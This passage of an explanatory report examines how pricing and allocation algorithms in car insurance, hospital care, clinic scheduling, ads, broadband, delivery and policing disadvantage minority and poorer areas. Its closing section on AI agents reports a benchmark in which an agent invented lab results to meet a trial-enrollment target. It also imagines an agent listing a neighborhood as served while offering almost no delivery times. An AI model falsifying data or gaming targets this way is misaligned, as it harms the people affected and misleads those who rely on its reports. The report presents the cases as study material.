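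ProPublica's *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates* reports that California made Nationwide and USAA change their rates in September 2017. A deputy commissioner said the companies had made "some subjective determinations" in some ZIP codes. Nationwide had made a "procedural error" in pooling, and USAA had not used updated industry figures where its own data were insufficient. The department expected the changes to remove most of the gaps, which ProPublica had put at 14% for Nationwide and 18% for USAA.

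The department nevertheless said that ProPublica had not revealed "valid legal issues", and it did not examine past rates. Consumers Union (2017), the policy arm of Consumer Reports, argued that the department should have examined them. Nobody reported whether drivers in minority areas saved money, or how much. The corrections took effect along with a general rate increase, and an insurer can close this kind of gap by raising prices in sparsely populated areas without lowering them in cities.

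### Whether average losses measure one driver's risk

The insurance industry's main objection was that ProPublica compared one driver's price with the losses of all drivers. *Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (Lynch, 2017) gives an example in which people who drive 10,000 miles a year cost $200 to insure and people who drive 5,000 cost $100. If everyone in a minority ZIP code drives 5,000 miles and the driver whose quotes the study used drives 10,000, she pays twice the local average loss without being overcharged. Lynch was chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group.

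ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied that they had compared minority ZIP codes with other ZIP codes that had similar accident costs (*ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite 'Errors' in Industry Criticism*, Insurance Journal, 2017). That answers Lynch's example but not the underlying problem. Suppose two ZIP codes both have average losses of $200, but everyone in the first drives 10,000 miles a year, while everyone in the second drives 5,000 miles on roads where each mile is twice as dangerous. The teacher who drives 13,000 miles would cost twice as much to insure in the second, so an accurate price would look like a disparity.

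The same problem can also hide a disparity. The Missouri Department of Insurance's *Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2018) reports that insurers classed 38% of cars as "non-preferred" risks in ZIP codes that were over 80% minority, compared with 25% in ZIP codes that were under 20% minority. Insurers put drivers in that category for past claims or violations, among other reasons. If these drivers account for a larger share of losses in minority areas, a driver with a clean record should pay less there than in a white area with the same average loss.

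Lynch also objected that the study did not account for policy limits in three of the four states. Only California's figures left out the part of a payout above the minimum coverage. If people in minority areas buy less coverage, their payouts understate the risk and exaggerate the gap.

Pooled payouts may also differ from what a particular insurer pays. ProPublica could check this for one company, Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in a California filing. Those losses had a correlation of only 0.43 with the state's figures, but when the reporters used them instead, the gap at Nationwide's subsidiary Allied grew from 14% to 21%. This result, though from only one insurer, counts against the idea that better data would always make the gap disappear.

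The curves fitted poorly. For some Illinois companies, average loss accounted for less than 10% of the variation in premiums among minority ZIP codes. ProPublica got similar results from medians and unfitted averages. It took the poor fit as a sign that premiums had little to do with risk, but the fit could also be poor because average loss is a noisy measure of risk. Suppose true risk averages $250 in minority ZIP codes and $150 elsewhere, and half the variation in recorded losses within each group is due to chance. For a ZIP code with a recorded loss of $250, the best estimate of true risk is then $250 if it is a minority ZIP code and $200 otherwise. An insurer that charged exactly for true risk would appear to charge these minority ZIP codes 25% more for the same risk.

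Noise of this kind could explain why prices in whiter areas outside Illinois stayed flat as recorded risk rose. Pooling, which is partly an attempt to correct for the noise, could also explain it. California had already adjusted its figures for small populations, so this explanation is weaker there.

### What loss ratios can and cannot settle

Regulators and insurers prefer to compare loss ratios, which are total claims divided by total premiums for the same drivers. If insurers overcharged minority areas, those areas should have lower loss ratios. In Missouri they had higher ones, at 70.1% in ZIP codes over 80% minority compared with 62.5% in those under 20%. The department wrote that ProPublica had gotten the analysis "entirely wrong".

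A higher loss ratio does not necessarily mean a better deal, because some of an insurer's costs, such as billing, do not grow with claims. If these come to $100 per policy, a customer with $150 in expected claims should pay $250, for a loss ratio of 60%, and one with $250 in expected claims should pay $350, for a ratio of 71%. Accurate pricing therefore produces higher loss ratios in areas with higher expected claims.

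Missouri's figures fit this explanation. In the tenth of areas with the lowest location surcharges, the average premium was $245 and the loss ratio was 48.7%, which left insurers about $126 per car after claims. In the tenth with the highest surcharges, the premium was $399 and the ratio was 65.9%, which left about $136. These amounts are rough because the premiums are for one level of coverage, while the ratios include all policies. They suggest that drivers in the high-surcharge areas did not get a better deal, but that insurers kept only slightly more from them.

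*Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021) presented an insurers' association's figures for the share of premiums paid out in claims in Illinois. In Chicago, the share was 55.0% in minority neighborhoods and 53.8% in non-minority ones. In the rest of the state, it was 57.2% and 58.5%. Lynch saw no sign of overcharging, but the figures partly support ProPublica's point about Chicago, where both shares were lower. Drivers in the city's minority neighborhoods paid about 6% more per dollar of claims than drivers in non-minority neighborhoods outside the city. ProPublica found much larger gaps for its single driver.

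Location surcharges were closely correlated with race even where loss ratios did not indicate overcharging. Across Missouri ZIP codes, the minority share of the population accounted for 70% of the variation in surcharges, which were nearly twice as high in the areas with the most minority residents as in those with the fewest.

The Missouri department argued that any method based only on geographic risk would separate areas by race. To test this, it estimated each area's claims after removing the part that residents' characteristics predicted, then grouped similar areas together. Minority share accounted for only 15% of the variation in these estimates. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier percentage, because it describes 33 large clusters and the department called its method "somewhat speculative". Even so, the test gives limited support for the claim that insurers' territories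 had to follow race so closely.

### Washington, where insurers cannot use location

Washington, D.C., prohibits insurers from setting car insurance prices by territory. *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, a November 2024 report by the city's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking, still found a large racial gap in premiums. The department collected data on policies from 2019 to 2021 and analyzed those covering one car and one driver, which make up 64% of the city's policies. Its consultants inferred each driver's race from name and address.

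Black drivers paid $1,031 a year on average and white drivers $705, a gap of $326. The consultants then used regression to compare drivers who were alike on four factors, including age and driving record, which reduced the gap to $295. Also accounting for marital status, coverage limits and past lapses in coverage reduced it to $271.

The department could match premiums with claims for 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020. The last column of this table shows average premiums minus average losses, and all dollar amounts are rounded.

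| Inferred group | Average premium | Average losses | Loss ratio | Left after losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 60% | $413 |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 43% | $489 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | 38% | $455 |
| White | $710 | $256 | 36% | $453 |

In this subset, Black drivers' premiums were 1.44 times white drivers', but their losses were 2.38 times as high. Insurers kept less from the average Black driver than from the average white driver, both as a share of the premium and in dollars. The result for Hispanic drivers is less clear. On average, they paid $149 more than white drivers and had $114 more in losses, so insurers kept about $35 more per driver.

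Insurers and a consumer group both found support in the report. According to Carrier Management, a trade publication, an association of property insurers pointed out that every group with higher premiums also had more claims and higher losses. Another association, NAMIC (2024), said the report "simply does not support" the idea of unfair discrimination. Consumer Federation of America's *Comments on Report on Market Conduct Examination* (2024), responding to a draft, found "clear evidence of unintentional bias". The insurers compared premiums with losses, while the consumer group objected to basing prices on credit, education and homeownership instead of driving.

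The $271 is the part of the gap that came from items the department lacked or had measured crudely, and is not an estimate of overcharging. Insurers calculate premiums by formula, so a regression that included every item in every insurer's formula would reduce the gap to zero, however fair or unfair the items were. American Academy of Actuaries (2024) listed several items the department lacked or had measured crudely, including annual mileage, type of vehicle, deductibles, and whether a policy covered more than liability. The department had also sorted driving records into just three categories, although insurers usually add a surcharge for each incident.

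The data on losses do not show why Black drivers had more claims. The department wrote that there was no evidence that they drove more dangerously, but it had no data on how anyone drove. It suggested that wealthier people are more likely to park off the street, live near better roads and pay for small repairs without filing a claim. It also noted that differences in police enforcement could affect driving records. These explanations do not reduce the cost of a claim to the insurer, but they are relevant to whether the city should respond by changing insurance prices or by repairing roads.

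### Credit scores and homeownership

The department did not collect credit scores or data on homeownership, although insurers in Washington commonly use both. The Consumer Federation of America found that drivers in the city with clean records paid an average of $557 if they had excellent credit, $854 with fair credit and $1,306 with poor credit. By its figures, 21.3% of Black consumers and 5.4% of white consumers have credit scores below 620, and 41.4% of Black people and 69.6% of white people are homeowners.

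To estimate roughly how much credit could matter, suppose those shares applied to Washington's drivers, everyone with a score below 620 paid the poor-credit price, and everyone else paid the excellent-credit price. The average Black driver would then pay about $119 more than the average white driver. Discounts for homeowners would widen the gap.

Whether this is proxy discrimination in the strict sense depends on why credit scores predict claims. An insurers' association told Congress in 2023 that it had studies linking credit scores to hard braking and acceleration. If that link explains why the scores predict claims, they are a proxy for how people drive. The department said it would accept braking data as a legitimate factor. For a proxy such as credit, it proposed a "balancing test" that would weigh how much the factor improves claim predictions against how far it acts as a proxy for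 race.

Kabler (2004), in *Insurance-Based Credit Scores*, compared credit scores across Missouri ZIP codes and found lower averages where incomes were low or minority populations were large. The study had no claims data, and insurers objected to that omission, as Claims Journal's *Mo. DOI Survey Reportedly Flawed in Approach and Results* (2004) reports. Twenty years later, the Washington department had claims data but no scores. An analyst would need both to find out whether scores predict claims equally well among people of the same race.

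The Washington and ProPublica studies measured almost entirely different things. ProPublica compared prices for the same driver at different addresses. That driver always had excellent credit and a degree, so the gaps ProPublica found exclude anything that credit or education adds to the price. The Washington gap includes the effects of credit and education but not location. The results therefore neither confirm nor contradict each other, and the two kinds of gap could add up in a state that permits all these factors. The Washington result also shows that a large disparity can remain when a state bans pricing by location, although the disparity might be larger without the ban.

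### British audits with and without insurers' data

British researchers first used price quotes, much as ProPublica had. *Discriminatory Pricing*, by Hann, Lynn and colleagues, summarizes research that the charity Citizens Advice published in 2022. Among 18,000 people who had sought its help with debt, people of color reported paying £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. The charity also commissioned 649 test quotes, using six invented customers and eight postcodes. Prices were at least £280 higher in postcodes where most residents were from ethnic minorities, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*.

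*Ethnicity penalty adds £280 to car insurance costs* reports that customers' names made no statistically significant difference to the quotes. White residents of these postcodes were therefore quoted the higher prices too. This is evidence against insurers guessing ethnicity from names, but it doesn't explain why insurance cost more at these addresses.

Later researchers tried to account for local risk. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* compares quotes for the same driver in two areas of Sandwell, near Birmingham, with similar official scores for accidents and crime. The average was £1,975 in Princes End and £2,796 in Great Bridge, which has a larger minority population. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025) describes over 1,000 quotes that the University of Bristol collected for a 40-year-old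 woman. The researchers could not directly explain a 15% to 20% increase in more deprived areas. However, public statistics on crime and collisions cover only part of what insurers pay.

In December 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, published the largest of these audits, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues. They matched each of 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024 to the ethnic make-up of a small area with 1,000 to 3,000 residents. The regulator could use insurers' own predictions of the claims cost of each policy, so the regression controlled for these as well as the customer's age, the type of policy and whether the area was urban.

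Most of the gap disappeared. In Luton, a town north of London where 43% of residents are from ethnic minorities, the difference fell from almost £300 to £28, on an average premium of £627. The remaining difference was £14 in Bristol and £4 in Ipswich. These are averages for whole towns and cities, so they can't be compared directly with a gap between two neighborhoods. Citizens Advice tested one Bristol postcode where 62% of residents were Black or South Asian. Scaling up the city's £14 in proportion to the minority share would give about £40 there, far below the £280 gap between that postcode and a mostly white one nearby.

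Operating costs, or risks missing from the insurers' predictions, could explain the remaining difference. Reynolds, in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, gives motoring convictions as an example of such a risk and says the regulator probably cannot know the cause of the difference. The sample also underrepresents minority areas. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity*, estimate that people from ethnic minorities make up 12.4% of the sample, compared with 18.3% of the population.

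The regulator's conclusion depends on the insurers' predictions being accurate. If their models overestimated claims in minority areas, accounting for those predictions would hide the overcharge. Barakov and colleagues found that predicted claims exceeded actual claims by a roughly constant amount across areas, though by somewhat more in the tenth of areas with the highest minority shares. As a percentage of predicted costs, the gap fell as the minority share rose. This is evidence against a large overestimate in minority areas. But actual claims were missing or zero for 53% of policies, so the researchers could not use them to repeat the main regression.

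Proxy discrimination can occur even when predictions are perfectly accurate. In the earlier example where the district was only a proxy for the group, the unawareness prices exactly matched each district's average claims. The British regulator's method would show no unexplained gap between those districts, and their loss ratios would be identical. The Washington department came closest to having the data to detect this. It had claims and inferred race for the same policies, but it lacked the credit scores and other factors it would have had to test.

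## How allocation by past demand, cost or response shortchanges underserved groups

A car insurer's model predicts claims, which the insurer will have to pay. A hospital or city that wants to know who needs a service rarely has a record of need, so its model predicts something already on file, such as spending, attendance or requests. Computer scientists call the quantity a model learns to predict its *target*, or label.

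Past use depends on access as well as need. As a rough rule,

recorded use = need × access,

where access is the share of people needing a service who manage to get it. Suppose 100 households in one district need a service and half of them can get it, while 60 households in another need it and 90% can get it. The records will list 50 users in the first district and 54 in the second. A model that predicts use perfectly will then rank the second district higher, and a more accurate model would not change that.

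### Health spending as a measure of sickness

The best evidence on this problem comes from a commercial program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues could examine the program's inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later health, which outsiders usually can't. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

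The inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The model was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for a program that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It also asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

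The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The scores did not reflect this difference because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. They had fewer planned treatments, such as visits to specialists, and more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

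The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital predicting next year's needs could not fully copy this simulation, because it used each patient's race and actual conditions. As a more practical test, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of inputs, still without race, and changed only the target.

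| Target | Black share of highest-risk 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. These patients accounted for less of the hospital's spending than those selected by predicted cost, which matters if the hospital runs the program to save money. However, these programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so total cost is a questionable target even for that purpose.

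Doctors' judgment corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers and the company were still working on a version for hospitals to use.

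The statistical corrections used in insurance would probably not have solved this. Last year's spending predicts next year's spending among Black patients and among white patients, so it is useful even when it does not stand in for race. A model that averaged out race's contribution, as a discrimination-free price does, could still give a low score to a sick patient who had received little care.

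### Clinic schedules and patients who may not come

Patients who miss appointments leave doctors idle, so some clinics book two people into the same slot. More advanced systems predict each patient's chance of coming, using past attendance and sometimes ZIP code or employment status. An optimizer then looks for the schedule that minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

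Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, illustrate the result with four half-hour slots and five patients, of whom C, D and E are Black and A and B are not. The efficient schedule gives A the first slot. D and E, the two patients least likely to come, share the second, C, the next least likely, has the third, and B has the last. Suppose C, D and E each have a 60% chance of coming, independently of one another. If they come, D and E each wait an average of 9 minutes and C almost 11, even though C has a slot alone. B waits an average of about 6 minutes, and A never waits.

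In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) tested such systems on the records of a large specialty clinic whose Black patients missed more appointments. The data covered about 40,000 appointments, according to Healthcare IT News. The systems made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. The researchers tried four corrections, two that changed the predictions and two that changed the optimizer's objective.

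| Correction | Remaining gap in waiting time | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 30% | none |
| Assume everyone is equally likely to come | none | 14% |
| Predict without socioeconomic data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimize waits for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimize waits for the racial group expected to wait longest | not statistically significant | 1% |

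Removing ZIP codes and similar data left a gap because the clinic's records of past absences also differed by race. The most effective correction kept the accurate predictions but changed how the optimizer used them, similar to the delivery simulation that rewarded orders from whichever region was behind. This correction requires the clinic to know each patient's race. The results come from one clinic, so the 30% gap and the 1% loss are not national estimates.

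These scheduling systems predict what the clinic wants to know, which is who will come, whereas the hospital program used its target as a stand-in for need. But the clinic gives the worst slots to people who may have missed appointments because of circumstances they could not control. In INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, gives transport problems as an example. Shanklin and colleagues warn that bad experiences can also discourage patients from seeking care, which would add to the absences that the next model is trained on.

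Clinics can also use no-show predictions to help patients attend. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, phoned patients who were likely to miss appointments and offered telehealth or transport to those who had trouble traveling. TechTarget reports that the no-show rate was 36% lower among Black patients who received calls than among those who did not.

Developers are still building models for double booking. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* (2025) describes one that predicts missed appointments partly from demographic data, and *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which booking based on predictions for individual patients beat simpler rules. Efficiency gives clinics a reason to adopt these systems, so how they distribute waiting time among patients still matters.

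### Buying the cheapest audience

An optimizer can also leave people out because they cost more to reach, even if nobody has underestimated their need or interest. *Algorithmic bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) reports a field test of an online ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The ad was meant to reach people regardless of gender, but the delivery algorithm showed it to fewer women than men. The algorithm optimized for cost-effectiveness, and showing ads to young women costs more because many advertisers want to reach them. According to a summary from the Lazaridis Institute, this applies especially to women aged 25 to 34.

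Suppose an employer has $100 to spend on an ad, and each view costs 2 cents for a man and 3 cents for a woman. If 3,000 men are online, the plan that maximizes total views shows the ad to all of them for $60 and spends the other $40 reaching 1,333 women, so 69% of the people who see the ad are men. Separate budgets of $40 for men and $60 for women would reach 2,000 of each. The employer would lose about 8% of its total views, and 50% more women would see the ad.

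The price of an ad view differs by gender because of what other advertisers will pay, so an employer that buys the cheapest views can reach mostly men without ever targeting them. Buying this way need not involve a proxy for gender, because the price is a real cost to the employer, as the distance to a warehouse is.

### Slower internet at the same price

Internet companies also decide which areas are worth the cost of better service. In October 2022 the news organization The Markup published an analysis of more than 800,000 internet offers from AT&T, Verizon, EarthLink and CenturyLink in 38 US cities. Its reporters looked up the offers at individual addresses and compared them with census data. For the same price, each company offered at least 200 megabits per second in some neighborhoods and less than 25 in others.

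In nine out of ten cities, the neighborhoods with the worst offers had lower incomes. In two-thirds of the cities with enough data to compare by race, the least white neighborhoods got the worst offers. The Markup also used the Home Owners' Loan Corporation's 1930s maps, which are available digitally for 22 of the cities. In all 22, the areas with the lowest grades were disproportionately likely to get the worst offers.

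AT&T called the analysis fundamentally flawed because it ignored the company's low-cost plan and a federal subsidy for poor households. These could lower a household's bill but not speed up its line, and the subsidy ended in 2024. CenturyLink denied considering race. USTelecom, an industry group, replied that old networks are not much cheaper to run than fiber and can cost more. That reasonably explains charging the same price for a slower line, but not why the slow lines were concentrated in poorer neighborhoods.

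The companies' criteria for upgrading lines were not public, so the analysis showed a disparity but did not identify the inputs or target that produced it. A company that laid fiber wherever it expected the most new revenue per dollar of construction could produce this pattern. If it used current subscriptions to estimate that revenue, it would also repeat the hospital program's mistake, because few people who would pay for a fast connection will pay the same price for a slow one. Demand in similar neighborhoods that already have fiber would be a better guide. Areas where fiber really would be unprofitable would still need a subsidy or a coverage requirement.

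### How retraining can erase demand

A disparity can grow when a company retrains its model on the results of its own decisions. If the company does not deliver to an area, people there cannot place orders, so the next model's training data contains no evidence of demand in that area.

In this invented example, a grocery company has one van that works ten shifts a week across two districts. Demand is the same in both, and each shift brings in 10 orders in either district. The company happens to start with six shifts in district A and four in B. Its model forecasts that each district's weekly demand next month will equal its last recorded weekly orders. At each retraining, the company moves two shifts to the district with the higher forecast, until the other has none left.

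| Stage | Forecast orders (A / B) | Shifts (A / B) | Recorded orders (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 6 / 4 | 60 / 40 |
| First retraining | 60 / 40 | 8 / 2 | 80 / 20 |
| Second retraining | 80 / 20 | 10 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Third retraining | 100 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

After two retrainings, B has no service, although its residents want groceries as much as A's do. The third forecast exactly matches the recorded orders, so an accuracy test would not reveal the mistake.

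The company could have avoided this by forecasting orders per shift, which were 10 in both districts at the start. Once B has no shifts, the company can't calculate that figure for B unless it occasionally sends the van there, which computer scientists call exploration. Exploration breaks the loop only if the company also accounts for how much service it offered. Suppose it reserves one shift a week for B, and that shift brings in 10 orders, the same as any shift in A. The forecasts of orders per shift will then be equal, and the company can restore B's service. If it forecasts total orders instead, it will compare A's 90 orders with B's 10 and leave B with its single shift.

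The weekly trial loses the company no orders here because demand is equal. If a shift in B brought in only 4 orders, the trial would reduce the van's deliveries from 100 orders to 94. One week would not be enough to estimate demand, since orders vary by chance. Residents may need months to notice a new service, and people who stopped ordering after poor service may be slow to return, so a short trial can underestimate demand.

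### A formal result from policing

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that even a small difference between areas can set off a feedback loop. They modeled an officer who chooses which of two areas to patrol each day by drawing a ball from an urn, with a different color for each area. The officer puts the ball back and adds another of the same color if the patrol finds a crime.

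Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send the officer to B about 52% of the time, but in the urn model, B's share of patrols approaches 100%. Even when the two areas have the same crime rate, the shares don't reliably approach an even split. They settle at a random level that depends on how many balls of each color the urn contained at the start.

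Including crimes reported by residents reduces the problem because the reports provide information about places officers did not visit. Ensign and colleagues illustrate this with two areas of Oakland, California, where estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the area with more of it. A model that learned only from crimes officers found eventually sent every patrol there. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives about 60%, assuming that residents report crimes at the true rate. A delivery company could similarly record searches from addresses it does not serve, but people who know it does not deliver to them may not bother to search.

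The proposed correction discards some of the crimes officers find. If officers go to an area 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes they discover there, and in an area they visit 10% of the time it drops 10%. With two areas, this offsets the extra crimes officers find by visiting one area more often. It serves the same purpose as counting orders per shift. In the simulations, the corrected model's allocations moved toward the true rates.

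The correction works partly because the urn always contains at least one ball of each color, so the officer always has some chance of visiting either area. A company that stops serving every district below a cutoff would have to deliberately serve some of those districts to keep learning about their demand. The proof also covers only a simple model that counts incidents, so a company that forecasts demand from other information, such as population or orders in similar districts, may avoid the loop.

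### Complaints as a measure of need

Recent evidence from city services is about the first step of the loop, in which records understate need, not the effects of repeated retraining. New York and Chicago rely on residents to report problems such as potholes and damaged trees. A neighborhood with few reports may have few problems, or its residents may be less likely to report them.

Duplicate reports help separate these explanations. Once someone has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is there, and the rate of further reports indicates how readily residents complain. If a second report typically arrives after two days in one neighborhood and ten days in another, a lack of reports from the second neighborhood is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes how Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied this method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department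 and over 900,000 reports in Chicago. They found substantial socioeconomic differences in how quickly people reported problems, even after accounting for the type of incident.

Inspections provide another check because they can reveal problems nobody has reported. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combined inspection ratings with complaints to 311, New York's line for city service requests. The combined model predicted actual conditions better than models trained on either source alone, especially where inspections were rare. It also estimated which demographic factors were associated with underreporting. A city that inspects some streets without waiting for complaints spends money to find needs its records miss, as a delivery company does when it reserves a shift for an unserved district.

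Library circulation figures can also conceal differences in access, according to research cited in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026). A city that assigned staff or opening hours by the number of loans could therefore give the least to branches that people already struggled to use. *Multi-Task Anti-Causal Learning for Reconstructing Urban Events from Residents' Reports* (2026) likewise warns that models that treat residents' reports as the truth can give distorted estimates, especially when neighborhoods differ in socioeconomic status.

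Even a system designed to be fair can make this error. *Scaling the Queue* proposes software for handling New York's complaints, whose objective includes equity between neighborhoods. The equity measure divides the number of complaints the city escalates by the number it receives, and the paper acknowledges that differences in reporting will affect the result unless the city corrects for them first. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 broken streetlights, but residents report 80 in one and 40 in the other. If the city escalates half of the complaints from each, the neighborhoods will score the same, although the city has escalated 40 complaints in one and only 20 in the other. The service rate in the delivery simulations has the same limitation, because it counts only the requests people make.

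## Whether autonomous AI agents widen the gaps

In the systems described so far, people chose the objective and the data and decided when to retrain the model. An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own data and tools and making the intermediate decisions itself. Most current agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text.

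No published study appears to compare results by neighborhood when an AI agent sets delivery areas, dispatch or local prices. Existing experiments test parts of that job, with mixed results.

### What an agent decides that an optimizer does not

The invented grocery company's optimizer received three numbers for each neighborhood: orders, cost and driver hours. It used the neighborhood's name only as a label. Suppose the company instead tells an agent to raise the profit on same-day delivery by 10%, and gives it the order records, web access and control of the delivery list.

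The agent now has to decide what counts as evidence of demand, which might be past orders, restaurant reviews or house prices. It might also make up a rule, such as dropping any ZIP code with fewer than 200 subscribers. A rule like that could have produced the gap at Roxbury in Amazon's delivery map. The agent might also read drivers' complaints about a street, or news stories about crime. And a language model has learned associations with the name "South Side" from many descriptions of the place and the people who live there.

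An agent can therefore bring race into a decision even if the company's records contain no demographic data, by looking up census figures or reacting to a place name. If it also updates its own forecasts, it can repeat the retraining loop from the previous section, and faster if it revises the delivery list daily instead of monthly.

The same freedom could also narrow the gaps. An agent that looks at a map might find that it is about to exclude three ZIP codes surrounded by served ones, and ask a manager whether the exclusion is justified. If it only runs the company's old optimizer on the old data, the gaps stay the same. Experiments should therefore compare an agent with the program it would replace, but most of those below do not.

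### Pressure to meet a target

An agent may break a rule if that is the easiest way to meet its target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which a performance target conflicted with legal, ethical or safety rules. In one task, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file had lab results within the limit. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 treated the other 25 results as probable data entry errors and replaced them with invented ones that met the limit.

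A delivery agent would face a similar conflict if it had to serve every ZIP code and meet a cost target too low to allow that. It could list a neighborhood as served but offer so few delivery times there that almost nobody could order.

Each task had two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only made clear that reaching it would be rewarded. The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for nine of the 12 models. Ordering the agent to reach the target raised the rate in eight models and lowered it in three, so softer wording is not a reliable safeguard. GPT-5.5's rate was 25% with the incentive and 17.5% with the order, a difference of only three runs out of 40.

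These rates come from tasks built to create a conflict, and Li and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often agents misbehave in real use. They also measure how often agents break rules, not who is harmed. Such pressure would widen a neighborhood gap only if the company had a rule protecting poorly served areas, because without one, an ordinary optimizer would already leave those areas out.

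A company may also let the agent decide how far to favor total output over equal shares. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 language models assigned tasks to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. Receiving a task counted as a benefit, like getting paid work. The allocating model could see the return on cost so far and how unequal the shares had become. In the table, equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so a score of 1 means everyone received the same number of tasks.

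| Who allocated the tasks | Equality of shares | Return on cost |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that chose whoever had received least | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| The 20 language models | 0.415 to 0.637 | 34.93 to 69.46 |
| A rule that chose among the best performers | 0.250 | 122.19 |

Shi and colleagues emphasize that the models favored efficiency and so produced severe inequality, and all 20 did allocate less equally than random choice. But for a company considering replacing a profit-maximizing optimizer, the relevant comparison is the rule in the last row, which was far more unequal than any of the models. The models narrowed the gap relative to that rule, although even the most productive one earned only 57% of the rule's return. This may partly reflect the limits of models from 2025, and a more capable agent could come closer to the rule in both return and inequality.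 The recipients also had no race, income or location, so the unequal shares don't show which people would lose.

### What models associate with a place

An agent that looks for customers, partner shops or pickup points will rely partly on what its model has learned about the city. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighborhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They sent nearly a million requests, using 320 invented user profiles. On average, 31.1% of the restaurants the models named did not match any real one nearby, and 94.2% of the real ones never came up.

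The models invented more restaurants in neighborhoods with fewer visitors, fewer Yelp reviews and fewer college graduates. With those factors held constant, they also invented more in higher-income neighborhoods, so poorer areas did not simply fare worse. Newer models did better, with the share of invented restaurants falling from 35.2% for GPT-4o mini to 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6 Luna still left out 91.1% of the real ones. Giving it web search did not reliably help.

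Next, the researchers gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants in each neighborhood and asked them to choose ten. The models then almost stopped inventing restaurants. They never chose 41.5% of the listed restaurants for any of the 320 profiles, though random selection would have picked practically every one at least once. Omissions were more common in neighborhoods with fewer online reviews and were not significantly associated with income.

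A delivery agent that chose restaurant partners this way would tend to start in well-reviewed areas. The company could use its own sales records to correct the mistake where it already delivers, but it has no such records for places it has never served.

A mortgage experiment shows more directly that information about a neighborhood can change a decision. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took real US applications that lenders had denied in 2023 and gave four small open models two versions of each, with the same income, debts and loan. One version described the applicant's actual census tract, which was at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30% Asian. The other described a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income.

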